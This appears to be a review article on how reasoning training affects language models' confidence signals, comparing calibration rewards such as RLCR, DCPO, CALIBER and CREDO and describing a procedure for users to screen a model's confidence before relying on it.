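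Ma and colleagues argue that RLVR distorts the model's internal representations, because a classifier they trained to predict correctness after GRPO had an average AUROC of only 0.575. But the classifier's input was token probabilities, and the plain log-probability score reached 0.749 on the same tests. The classifier therefore failed to use information that was in its input, so its low AUROC doesn't show that the model lost it.

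To find out what training removes, researchers would need to probe a model's hidden states and ask for its confidence on the same answers, before and after RLVR. If the probe's AUROC held steady while the AUROC for verbal confidence fell, the model would still have the information about which answers were wrong but would be expressing less of it. If both fell, the model would probably have lost some of that information.

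### Decoding a signal and showing that the model uses it

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To examine whether R1-Distill-Llama-8B uses what a probe finds, Zhang and colleagues stopped the model based on the probe's confidence. Stopping as soon as the probe was 85% confident in an answer saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 88.6% to 88.2%. They conclude that the model has the information but doesn't use it efficiently.

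A model may also keep checking its answer because training rewards only the final answer and doesn't penalize extra checking. Even a model that is 85% sure then has an incentive to continue, so needless checking doesn't show that the model can't use its own confidence.

Steering gives stronger evidence about whether models use their confidence signal, because it changes their activations directly. Cheng and colleagues asked models to rate each proposed answer from 0 to 9, then used the ratings to find a confidence direction, much as Kumaran did with Gemma 4. Pushing the activations towards low confidence lowered the ratings by 3 to 5 points and raised the probability of a next word like "Wait" by 0.36 to 0.42. Pushing the other way made such words less likely. Steering along a direction that separated final answers from earlier proposals also changed how often the models reconsidered, but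 it changed their ratings much less.

So the same internal change can affect both a model's reported confidence and its decision to continue. Cheng and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the models normally use the direction this way. Even without steering, though, an answer's position along the direction correlated with whether the model was about to stop in Olmo 3 (0.49) and Qwen 3 (0.64), whose training included RLVR. In traces that ended with a wrong answer, the correlations were still 0.36 and 0.58, while the models' ratings were almost unrelated to stopping. Something related to confidence may therefore influence the decision without appearing in the rating. But the researchers built the direction from the models' reports, so it may not separate right answers from wrong ones.

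Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, looked for directions that represent correctness itself. They trained a 3-million-parameter model on a number puzzle, in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and backtracks when a path fails. A program can check at every step whether the target is still reachable, so the labels are exact. By the end of a trace, probes predicted the final answer's correctness with an AUROC of about 0.94.

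Steering along these directions didn't reliably improve the answers. In the most successful attempts on 256 puzzles, it corrected five wrong answers but made three or four right ones wrong. In another attempt, it corrected three and made seven wrong.

This shows that a signal can be decodable without being useful for steering, but not that the model ignores it. Steering towards "correct" might make the model rate a bad path as promising, but it wouldn't make the path any better, so it needn't produce correct answers. If the model used the signal, it might backtrack less often when steered that way. Steering did change how often the model backtracked, but not in a consistent pattern. The model also learned by imitating searches rather than through RLVR, so we can't learn from it what rewarding correct answers does.

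Nwadike and colleagues also criticise Zhang and colleagues' work for lacking a causal test. They add that the models may have seen the MATH problems in training, so a probe might partly detect memorised answers.

### Doubts that no longer mark errors

Reasoning training also makes models express doubt more often in their traces. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, used GPT-4o to label nine kinds of behaviour in 15,282 traces from 15 small open models. Depending on the test, thinking models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of their traces, compared with 4% to 28% for other models. Thinking models also corrected themselves more often.

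For each behaviour, they calculated a lift:

lift = accuracy when the behaviour is present − accuracy when it is absent

Across the text-only models, acknowledging uncertainty had a lift of −14 percentage points, so answers were less often right when the trace expressed doubt. But models probably express more doubt on hard questions. To control for difficulty, Nyandwi and colleagues used the instruct and thinking versions of Qwen3-4B to generate eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems, then compared traces for the same problem.

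In the instruct version, traces with doubt were still 9 points less accurate than those without. In the thinking version, the difference was less than 1 point and could easily be chance, so the model's doubts didn't help separate its right answers from its wrong ones on the same problem. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence became more informative when they removed the hedging phrases from its traces.

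Self-correction was a stronger sign of accuracy in the thinking version than in the instruct version. Traces in which the model corrected itself were more accurate than those in which it didn't, by 27 points in the thinking version and 8 in the instruct version. A reward for correct answers would produce this pattern if it reinforced only the doubts that lead to a correction. But the comparison covers one small model on one set of problems, and it doesn't show that RLVR caused the difference.

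One of the largest lifts needs more caution. When GPT-4o judged that a model's confidence matched the strength of its reasoning, the text-only models were right 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% otherwise. But GPT-4o could see the correct answer, so it may have called a confident trace overconfident because the trace's answer was wrong. This lift therefore can't show that a user without the correct answer could find errors in the same way.

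## Does rewarding honest confidence restore the signal?

Rewarding a model for honest confidence as well as for correct answers makes its stated confidence much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have shown this in models of up to 30 billion parameters, mainly on questions like those in training. The gains are usually smaller on unfamiliar questions, where sometimes only the average level of confidence improves.

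These experiments also provide evidence about what flattens the signal. The models still reason before they answer, and the main change is to the reward. If the signal comes back, that suggests reasoning alone isn't enough to flatten it, though the new reward could also have taught the models to compensate for damage done by reasoning.

### A reward that is highest for an honest number

The Brier score is the squared gap between a stated confidence and the outcome. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from the usual reward for a correct answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. Then

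reward = y − (c − y)²

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer has a chance p of being right, the average is

expected reward = p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The squared term is zero only when c equals p, so the model gets the highest average reward, p², by reporting its true chance of being right. With p = 0.6, reporting 60% confidence gives an average reward of 0.36, and reporting 100% gives 0.20.

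Since p² grows with p, the model still gains from getting more answers right. Some other rewards for honesty lack this property. With the Brier part alone, the model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state zero confidence and receive no penalty. The logarithmic score, another common measure, can favor a deliberate error even when a right answer earns an extra point. An honest model with a 50% chance of being right would then average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the zero it would get for a deliberate error stated with zero confidence.

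The Brier reward favours discrimination as well as calibration. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half. The table shows the average Brier penalty for three ways of reporting confidence.

| Stated confidence | Average penalty | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Always 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
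| 90% or 30%, as appropriate | 0.15 | 0 | 0.81 |

Confidence reports are useful for finding errors when they are lower for wrong answers than for right ones. But an overconfident model can remove most of its Brier penalty just by lowering every report to its average accuracy, so a large fall in the Brier score may include little improvement in separating right answers from wrong ones.

The reward also doesn't encourage abstaining. If a model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is p², which is above zero unless p is zero. A model that is 5% sure should still answer and say 5%, leaving the user to decide what to do with the answer.

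### The same reward in five studies

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had no earlier reasoning training, on mathematics or on HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from several paragraphs. Four studies from 2026 also trained models with RLCR, mostly to compare it with a new method. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) used two models from Cohere. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B, as Ma and colleagues did.

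In the table, each arrow runs from a model trained only for correctness to one trained with RLCR. The test questions are of the same kind as the training questions.

| Study and model | Questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC before training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
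| Finlay and colleagues, 7B | Mathematics | 78.9% → 78.6% | 0.21 → 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.50 → 0.75 |
| Finlay and colleagues, 30B | Mathematics | 83.3% → 82.6% | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.53 → 0.81 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 57.4% → 56.5% | 0.37 → 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.53 → 0.75 |
| Ma and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Code | 51.4% → 48.2% | 0.29 → 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.84 |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.32 → 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.73 → 0.82 |
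| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.78 → 0.83 |
| Fan and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Code | 58.1% → 55.3% | 0.18 → 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.75 → 0.82 |

RLCR gave the higher AUROC in all nine rows, by 0.06 to 0.28. Accuracy changed by only a few points, so the gains can't come mainly from correcting confident errors.

Rewarding honest confidence restored a lost signal in only some of these results. Qwen2.5-7B's confidence was barely better than chance before any training, so RLCR created most of its signal. In four of the nine rows, training for correctness alone had not lowered the AUROC, so there was no loss to reverse.

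Most of RLCR's improvement in Brier score on HotpotQA came from correcting the average level of confidence. The correctness-only model had a calibration error of 0.37, equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.50, as we'd expect from a model that says 100% nearly every time. RLCR reduced the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21, but always saying 62% would have reduced it to about 0.235. More than four-fifths of the improvement was therefore possible without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The rest corresponds to the rise in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69, which helps a user find errors.

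The prompt also differed between the two models. The RLCR model wrote an analysis of its possible mistakes before giving a number, while the correctness-only model just completed a sentence about its confidence. When Damani and colleagues had the correctness-only model write the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they had the RLCR model skip the analysis, its error rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the correction to the overall level of confidence evidently came from the reward, not the prompt. The test is less informative about discrimination, because without the analysis the RLCR model's Brier score was 0.23, about what it would get by reporting 62% confidence on every answer.

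### Does honest confidence cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that RLCR improves calibration at the expense of accuracy. In their analysis, training can lower an overconfident model's average confidence by making its high-confidence responses less likely. Those responses are more often right, so this works against the reward for correctness. Damani and colleagues prove that the best possible model is both accurate and honest, which is compatible with this argument because the conflict arises during training toward that optimum.

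To avoid the conflict, Ma and colleagues developed decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then its confidence. The reward for correctness adjusts only the reasoning and answer, and the reward for confidence adjusts only the confidence score. The target for that score combines whether this answer is right with how often the model's other attempts at the problem succeed.

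Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy on five mathematics tests, with a calibration error of 0.128. The table gives its AUROC on three of them.

| Test | Correctness only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.475 | 0.782 | 0.861 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.556 | 0.823 | 0.914 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.568 | 0.621 | 0.951 |

RLCR's loss of accuracy is less clear than Ma and colleagues suggest. RLCR averaged 56.5%, while the correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer and 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. Against the 57.4% result, RLCR did worse on the two AIME tests, which have only 30 problems each, and better on the other three. Fan and colleagues provide better evidence of a loss, since they averaged three training runs and found drops of two to three points in both mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues, however, found a small gain.

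DCPO's advantage over RLCR also varies between studies. Fan and colleagues found that in mathematics DCPO was more accurate than RLCR (72.2% against 68.2%) and had a slightly higher AUROC, but was worse calibrated. Wang and colleagues found RLCR slightly ahead on accuracy and clearly ahead on AUROC (0.824 against 0.782). Separating the two rewards may help, but it doesn't seem to be necessary for a useful signal.

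A model can reach a high AUROC on MATH-500 by learning which problems it finds hard, without detecting errors in particular answers. One variant of DCPO trained the confidence score to match only the model's success rate on each problem, which is the same for right and wrong attempts. It reached an AUROC of 0.874 on MATH-500, slightly above the full method's 0.861. The full method did better on the two AIME tests, where judging the individual answer may matter more.

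### Confidence before and after thinking

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, rewards two confidence scores in each response. The model gives the first before it thinks, and the target is its success rate over several attempts at the problem. It gives the second after answering, and the target is whether that answer is right.

On mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model got 78.0% of the answers right with CALIBER. Its second score had a calibration error of 0.028 and an AUROC of 0.806, compared with 0.092 and 0.753 for RLCR. For the 30-billion-parameter model, which got 81.7% right, the two methods were almost equal, with calibration errors of 0.022 and 0.029 and AUROCs of 0.797 and 0.807. These results may be slightly too favorable for all the methods, because Finlay and colleagues used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report.

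They also trained a version that stated its confidence only before thinking. In the larger model, this version had a calibration error of 0.023, nearly the lowest of all, but an AUROC of 0.508. Its Brier score was 0.143, and a model with the same 82.8% accuracy would score 0.142 by reporting 82.8% confidence on every question. It had apparently learned its overall accuracy but almost nothing about which answers were wrong, although learning that would have earned it a higher reward.

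Comparing the two scores shows what thinking adds. On three sets of unfamiliar questions, the smaller CALIBER model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points from the first score to the second when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong. A model can evidently use its reasoning trace to revise its confidence in the right direction. If reasoning mainly made models more confident in whatever they had written, confidence should have risen on the wrong answers too.

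### When the scores start out crowded

A reward can teach a model to report 60% confidence only if the model sometimes does so already. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each training problem from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of each model's responses reported confidence below 50%, and the scores clustered on a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

They analyse a simplified case in which the model chooses from a fixed list of confidence values. The push that training gives to each value is

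push = probability of choosing the value × (its expected reward − the average expected reward)

Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model can report either 95% or 60% confidence. If it reports 60% only once in 100 times, training's push towards 60% is about 0.0012. If it reported each value half the time, the push would be about 0.031, some 25 times as strong. Training may therefore correct the most overconfident models more slowly than others.

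Wang and colleagues' remedy, CalibSFT, adds a stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem 50 times, and each response gets a new confidence score halfway between the success rate on that problem and the response's own result, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, the right ones get 70% and the wrong ones 20%. Wang and colleagues then select equal numbers of responses at each confidence level and train the model on them. The model learns confidence scores from all the selected responses, but it learns reasoning only from those with right answers.

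Using CalibSFT before RLCR raised AUROC over eight mathematics tests from 0.824 to 0.863 compared with RLCR alone. Calibration error fell from 0.145 to 0.086, and accuracy rose from 65.3% to 67.2%. CalibSFT also improved AUROC and calibration for the four other confidence rewards Wang and colleagues tried. With RLCR on Gemma 4 E2B, it raised average AUROC over six tests from 0.705 to 0.740.

Crowded confidence scores seem to slow learning more than they prevent it. Wang and colleagues report that AUROC didn't improve while RLCR was training Qwen3-8B from its usual crowded scores, but on their final mathematics tests, the same method raised AUROC from 0.719 to 0.824. Another confidence reward, C3RL, failed without CalibSFT, leaving AUROC at 0.684, below its starting value.

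### Reading the confidence instead of asking for it

Fan and colleagues avoid the problem of crowded numbers by having the model report confidence through a pair of special tokens, one for high and one for low. Their method, CREDO, calculates

confidence = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

from the probabilities the model gives the two tokens. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the confidence is 75%. The result can take any value between 0 and 1. Training can also adjust it directly, because the calculation shows how a small change in the model would change the confidence. With a number that the model writes as text, training can only try different numbers and reward the better ones.

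In one training run on mathematics, Qwen3-8B with CREDO got 75.3% of the answers right, with a calibration error of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.933. In the same run, RLCR got 68.2% right, with a calibration error of 0.167 and an AUROC of 0.837. On code, CREDO got 61.4% right, with a calibration error of 0.052 and an AUROC of 0.869. CREDO also led on mathematics with the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.

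The finer scale matters to anyone who has to choose a cut-off. On mathematics, CREDO's scores allowed 372 possible cut-offs, compared with 15 for RLCR. The most confident half of CREDO's answers were 98.6% correct on average over three runs, compared with 95.2% for RLCR and 92.7% for the correctness-only model. Some of this accuracy advantage comes from CREDO's higher overall accuracy. Users of a commercial model would see these scores only if the developer chose to display them.

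### What correctness-only training leaves behind

Fan and colleagues also recalculated the other models' confidence without retraining them. A model that writes 0.9 may have given 0.8 nearly the same probability, so the researchers averaged the possible digits, weighted by their probabilities. The table shows the AUROC for mathematics, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Number the model wrote | Average over possible digits |
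|---|---|---|
| None | 0.644 | 0.765 |
| Correctness only | 0.775 | 0.864 |
| RLCR | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| DCPO | 0.848 | 0.858 |

With this reading, the correctness-only model separated right answers from wrong ones as well as the models trained for honest confidence. The probabilities contained the information, and much of it was lost when the model wrote a single number. Training for correctness had also improved this separation compared with the original model. In a single run, Fan and colleagues also attached a separate classifier to a correctness-only model, and the classifier predicted which answers were right with an AUROC of 0.902.

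Damani and colleagues found a similar gap on HotpotQA, but not in mathematics. On HotpotQA, the correctness-only model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, while its answer-token probabilities reached 0.72, slightly above the 0.69 for RLCR's stated confidence. In mathematics, the answer-token probabilities reached only 0.52, perhaps because the model had already reached an answer in its reasoning.

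The two-stage method ReDoubt gives further evidence about the cause. It starts from a model trained only for correctness and then trains only its confidence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this raised AUROC in mathematics from 0.732 to 0.811, while accuracy rose only from 64.2% to 65.6%. The model didn't have to unlearn its reasoning to give better confidence reports. But the second stage may have taught it a new way to assess answers, not just to report what it already knew.

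Given these results, the reward explains the flat confidence signals in these models better than reasoning does. The added honesty reward favors confidence reports that use the model's information about its own errors. But the original models often reported their confidence poorly too, so correctness-only training can't be the whole cause. The amount of reasoning also varied widely. On HotpotQA, the models that Damani and colleagues trained wrote fewer than 250 tokens on average, far less than DeepSeek-R1 often writes. Wang and colleagues tested RLCR with budgets of around 10,000 tokens on one competition, but compared calibration and accuracy there, not discrimination.

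### Unfamiliar questions

Honest confidence learned in one subject doesn't fully transfer to another. Wang and colleagues also tested their mathematics-trained models on eight sets of general questions. RLCR raised AUROC from the original model's 0.657 to 0.694, a gain of about 0.04, compared with 0.10 in mathematics. Its calibration error was still 0.31. Adding CalibSFT raised AUROC to 0.713 and reduced calibration error to 0.18, but CalibSFT without reinforcement learning left AUROC at 0.612, below the original model's.

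When Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA with RLCR, its AUROC on six other datasets, including mathematics and science, rose to 0.68, from 0.54 before training. Training with the correctness reward gave 0.50. The model they trained on mathematics reached only 0.60 on five other datasets. Adding a short supervised stage on DeepSeek-R1's analyses of possible errors raised that to 0.66 but cut accuracy on those datasets from 50.9% to 43.8%.

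Training on mathematics made the 7-billion-parameter CALIBER model less overconfident on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but no better at picking out its errors. Its calibration error fell from 0.419 to 0.093, while its AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. In the 30-billion-parameter version, AUROC rose from 0.626 to 0.731. RLCR didn't improve the larger model's AUROC, and the RLCR-trained model answered only 42.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 59.9% for the version rewarded only for correctness.

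On SimpleQA, which is harder still, the 7-billion-parameter models answered only about 5% of the factual questions correctly. RLCR's calibration error was 0.546, much better than the correctness-only model's 0.789, but it still implies an average confidence of roughly 60%. A user who accepted answers at that confidence would get mostly wrong ones.

Fan and colleagues tested transfer between mathematics and code. A model trained on code with RLCR had an AUROC of 0.815 on mathematics, close to the 0.831 for the model trained on mathematics. Both subjects call for step-by-step solutions that a program can check, so transfer between them is probably easier than transfer from mathematics to trivia.

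### Numbers but not decisions

The main experiments in all five studies score the confidence a model reports, not its decision to keep or withdraw an answer. Fan and colleagues come closest to testing that decision when they keep only a model's most confident answers, but the researchers apply the cut-off, not the model. Better confidence scores don't necessarily lead to better decisions about which answers to withdraw. DeepSeek-R1 gave informative confidence scores on MMLU but withdrew nearly every answer on Cacioli's battery, and a Brier reward neither rewards nor penalizes the decision to withdraw.

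None of the trained models is a frontier model either. Larger models make fewer mistakes on the mathematics problems used for training, so they would need harder problems to produce enough errors to learn from. The missing test of decisions is easier to run because Damani and colleagues have released their models. Anyone could give the correctness-only and RLCR versions the same keep-or-withdraw probe and compare how often each withdraws its right and wrong answers.

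## How can a user check a confidence signal before relying on it?

A user can test a confidence signal by giving the model questions with known answers and comparing its confidence when it is right and when it is wrong. Cacioli's screening procedure for this needs only four counts and a few intervals, but the main difficulty is collecting enough wrong answers.

### Checking the raw responses

The first step is to remove everything that isn't the model's own judgement of an answer, including questions the model declined, answers the software couldn't read, and confidence values the software filled in. The user should also report how many of each they removed. Skipping this step led to the false claim about DeepSeek-R1, because the analysis scored declined questions as confident errors.

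It also led to a false result for GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model in the Atlas. Cacioli's software looked for a number after "Confidence:", then for any whole number from 0 to 100, and recorded 50 if it found neither, as happened for 980 of the model's 1,500 responses. His original analysis treated these values as the model's own and gave an AUROC of 0.530. He described this as a distinct kind of failure, in which confidence varied a lot but barely tracked correctness. He also inferred that training matters more than size, because the much smaller GPT-oss-20B had done better. He has withdrawn both claims. On the 518 usable responses, the AUROC is 0.800.

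The default score of 50 hid the signal in the AUROC, which compares the scores of right and wrong answers in pairs. The model was about 90% accurate whether or not it stated a score, so only about 12% of these pairs compared two genuine scores. Another 42% compared 50 with 50, which counts as a tie. The remaining 46% compared a genuine score with a default. If nearly all the genuine scores were above 50, the genuine score was higher in those pairs whether it belonged to the right or the wrong answer. Together, the pairs give an AUROC of about 0.53, as in the original analysis.

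The corrected figure isn't a reliable estimate for all 1,500 questions either, because the 518 responses aren't a random sample. The share of missing scores ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall.

A user can check for this problem by counting how often each confidence value occurs and reading some responses behind any unusually common one. GPT-oss-120B never gave a score of 50 itself, so anyone reading its raw responses would have seen the error at once.

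### Four counts and three checks

The user then sorts the remaining answers into a two-by-two table. Scores from 0 to 100 need a cut-off, which the user should choose in advance. The table below shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the 452 battery questions with fixed keys. The counts are calculated from the rates Cacioli reports.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 406 | 23 |
| Withdrawn | 14 | 9 |

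The user then makes three checks in order:

1. **Withdrawals on right answers.** Sonnet withdrew 14 of 420, or 3.3%. A signal fails if this rate is at least 50% and the lower end of its 95% interval is above 40%.
2. **Confidence on errors.** Sonnet kept 23 of its 32 errors, or 72%. A signal fails if this rate is at least 95% and the lower end of its interval is above 90%.
3. **Direction.** Sonnet's withdrawal difference was +0.248, with an interval from 0.120 to 0.421. A signal fails if the whole interval is below zero, which would mean that it is inverted. It passes only if it has cleared the first two checks and the whole interval is above zero.

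Sonnet passes. Many signals are indeterminate, either because a rate crosses its limit but the interval is too wide to confirm it, or because the interval for the difference includes zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, kept 23 of its 24 errors (95.8%), but the interval goes down to 79.8%. Cacioli calculates a rate only from at least ten answers.

The test also gives a warning if at least 95% of a model's decisions are the same, but this doesn't affect the verdict. A model that is right 95% of the time and keeps all its right answers will trigger the warning even if it withdraws every error. Eight of the 20 models in the battery triggered it, and five of those eight passed.

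### How many questions are enough?

Suppose a model keeps every one of its n errors. The lower end of the 95% interval for its true rate is then

lower end = n / (n + 3.84)

This is above 90% only if n is at least 35. The formula doesn't include the number of right answers, so only errors count. If the model withdraws a few errors, the observed rate is closer to 90%, and the user needs more errors to establish that the true rate is above it.

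The table shows how many errors Cacioli's rule requires and how many questions would produce that many errors on average at different accuracy levels.

| Share of errors kept | Errors needed | Questions at 80% accuracy | Questions at 90% | Questions at 95% | Questions at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35 | 175 | 350 | 700 | 3,500 |
| 97% | 71 | 355 | 710 | 1,420 | 7,100 |
| 96% | 97 | 485 | 970 | 1,940 | 9,700 |
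| 95% | 139 | 695 | 1,390 | 2,780 | 13,900 |

Establishing blanket confidence in a model that is 95% accurate takes roughly 700 to 2,800 questions. Even at the low end, the user should plan on about 900, which gives a 95% chance of at least 35 errors, because 700 will produce fewer than 35 nearly half the time. Ten of the 20 models in the battery made fewer than 35 errors, so the test could not have established blanket confidence in any of those ten.

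In Cacioli's simulations, the procedure was more reliable when the test included more errors. A model that kept 90% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones passed 77% of the time with 40 errors and 99% of the time with 150. Another model's signal was weakly inverted, so it kept 85% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones. The procedure detected this inversion 40% of the time with 40 errors and 92% of the time with 150.

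Measuring an AUROC precisely takes even more errors. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for choosing test tasks that are large enough:

standard error of AUROC ≲ 1 / (2√N)

Here N is the size of the smaller group, which for an accurate model is the questions it got wrong. With 40 errors, the standard error could be about 0.08. A 95% margin of ±0.05 requires about 400 errors by this rule, or 8,000 questions for a model that is 95% accurate. These figures are only for planning, because the actual standard error also depends on the size of the larger group and the spread of the scores.

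Verdicts are also unstable when a model makes few errors, which is largely why only six of the 20 battery models reliably got the same verdict when tested on half the questions. Gemma 3 1B did so only 27% of the time, even though it made 138 errors on the full set. Its withdrawal difference was only 0.106, with an interval from 0.012 to 0.203. Halving the data widens that interval by about 40%, enough to include zero. A full test is more stable than one on half the questions, but a pass still deserves little weight when the interval barely excludes zero.

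### What can a user gain from a signal that passes?

If a user keeps only the most confident half of each model's battery answers, Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rises from 92.9% to 96.9%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's rises only from 94.7% to 95.0%. That user would therefore do better with Sonnet, although it is less accurate across all its answers.

The signal also helps someone who can check the less confident half of the answers. That half contained about 25 of Sonnet's 32 errors, so a reviewer would find about 78% of them. With Gemini, the reviewer would find about 53%, hardly better than the 50% expected from checking a random half. These figures come from few errors, and many answers had the same confidence level, so a user would have to break ties at random to pick out exactly half.

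A model can pass and still gain less than this. Gemma 3 27B also passed, but it withdrew only six of its 56 errors, along with 11 right answers. Discarding those 17 answers would raise its accuracy from 87.6% to 88.5%. The user still has to decide how large a gain makes the signal worth using.

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee a low error rate above a particular cut-off either. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) tested six systems that, like Jev, assign a probability to each option. Each had 1,273 usable answers except GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which had 1,271 because two of its responses failed.

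| System | AUROC | Share of answers at 0.90 or above | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 0.901 | 69% | 1.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.895 | 77% | 2.7% |
| Clef | 0.865 | 65% | 3.4% |
| Mercury Decide | 0.865 | 82% | 7.4% |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 80% | 10.8% |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 16% | 3.0% |

Clef and Mercury Decide have the same AUROC, but a user who accepted every answer with a confidence of 0.90 or above would get more than twice the error rate with Mercury Decide as with Clef. Kev 4B has the lowest AUROC, and its error rate above the cut-off is fairly low only because so few of its answers reach it. Before relying on a cut-off, a user should measure both the error rate above it and the share of answers that reach it.

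### Using confidence to decide when to try again

A low-confidence answer can also be a reason for the model to try again. Cao, Qin and colleagues (*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, 2026) built a metacognitive harness, software that uses a model's confidence reports to control how many attempts it makes, and tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Before working on the problem, the model rates how likely it is to know the answer. It then solves the problem and rates its confidence again. A small classifier uses the two scores to decide whether to accept the answer or request another attempt, up to four. On a retry, the model sees its earlier answers and its reasons for doubting them, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat a mistake. If there are several attempts, a separate session picks one without seeing the confidence scores.

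Across 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. The average cost per question rose from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and having a model choose between them reached 53.7% and cost $1.42. Having the model criticise and revise its own answer reached 52.4% for $0.45, a smaller total gain but a larger one per extra dollar.

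It is less clear how much of the gain came from the confidence scores. On a separate sample of 100 questions, the harness got 47.0% right, about one question more than the 45.7% from retrying at random with the same average number of attempts. There is better evidence that the scores helped the harness decide when to stop. When it stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the stopping was random.

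The gains came from questions where the model's initial confidence was low, on which accuracy rose from 16% to 42%. Accuracy fell from 67% to 64% on high-confidence questions. Confidence also didn't help to pick the best attempt at a question, since choosing the attempt with the highest score got 44% right, the same as using the first attempt.

Before building the harness, Cao and colleagues tested nine models on 100 other questions. They required an AUROC of at least 0.60 and a calibration error of at most 0.15 for each confidence score and for the two combined. Only Sonnet 4.6 met every requirement. Several others ranked their answers well but gave badly scaled numbers, and a user can correct the scaling with a small set of questions with known answers. For a GPT-oss model, confidence after answering had an AUROC of 0.873 and a calibration error of 0.408. Combining its two scores with a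 fitted classifier gave a calibration error of 0.056.

But a hundred questions can be too few even for this test. One model, Trinity, got only four right, so its AUROC depended on those four answers. Cao and colleagues ran the full harness only with Sonnet 4.6 and haven't tested it on long tasks where a model acts as an agent.

### How well tested is the screening procedure?

The numerical limits come from the first version of the procedure, but after seeing the data, Cacioli changed which answers to exclude and what counts as a pass. Under the earlier rules, a simulated model that kept a random 80% of its answers passed about half the time, so he added a requirement that the withdrawal difference be measurably above zero. This sensible correction changed the verdicts for Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano from a pass to indeterminate. Nobody has tested the revised rules on new keep-or-withdraw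 data.

Because of the added requirement, the procedure also can't detect a useful signal that a direct test of the withdrawal difference would miss. But it does give a likely reason for a failure, which helps the user decide what to try next.

The original evidence that the procedure predicts whether a signal is useful in practice was close to circular. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) reported that models with a passing signal had much higher AUROCs than models that failed. Strong agreement between the verdicts and the AUROCs was almost inevitable, because he calculated both from the same answers and nearly the same decisions. The verdict used the keep-or-withdraw choice, and the AUROC used that choice together with the bet.

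The paper also described a check in which Cacioli screened models on half the questions and calculated their AUROCs on the other half. In a later correction, he reported that the analysis had used fixed verdicts instead of screening each half again. He has withdrawn the claim of validation and now presents the relationship as only descriptive.

To validate a confidence signal properly, a user would set the rules first and screen models on one set of questions. The user would then measure, on new questions from the intended task, how many errors they avoid by following the signal and how many right answers they lose.
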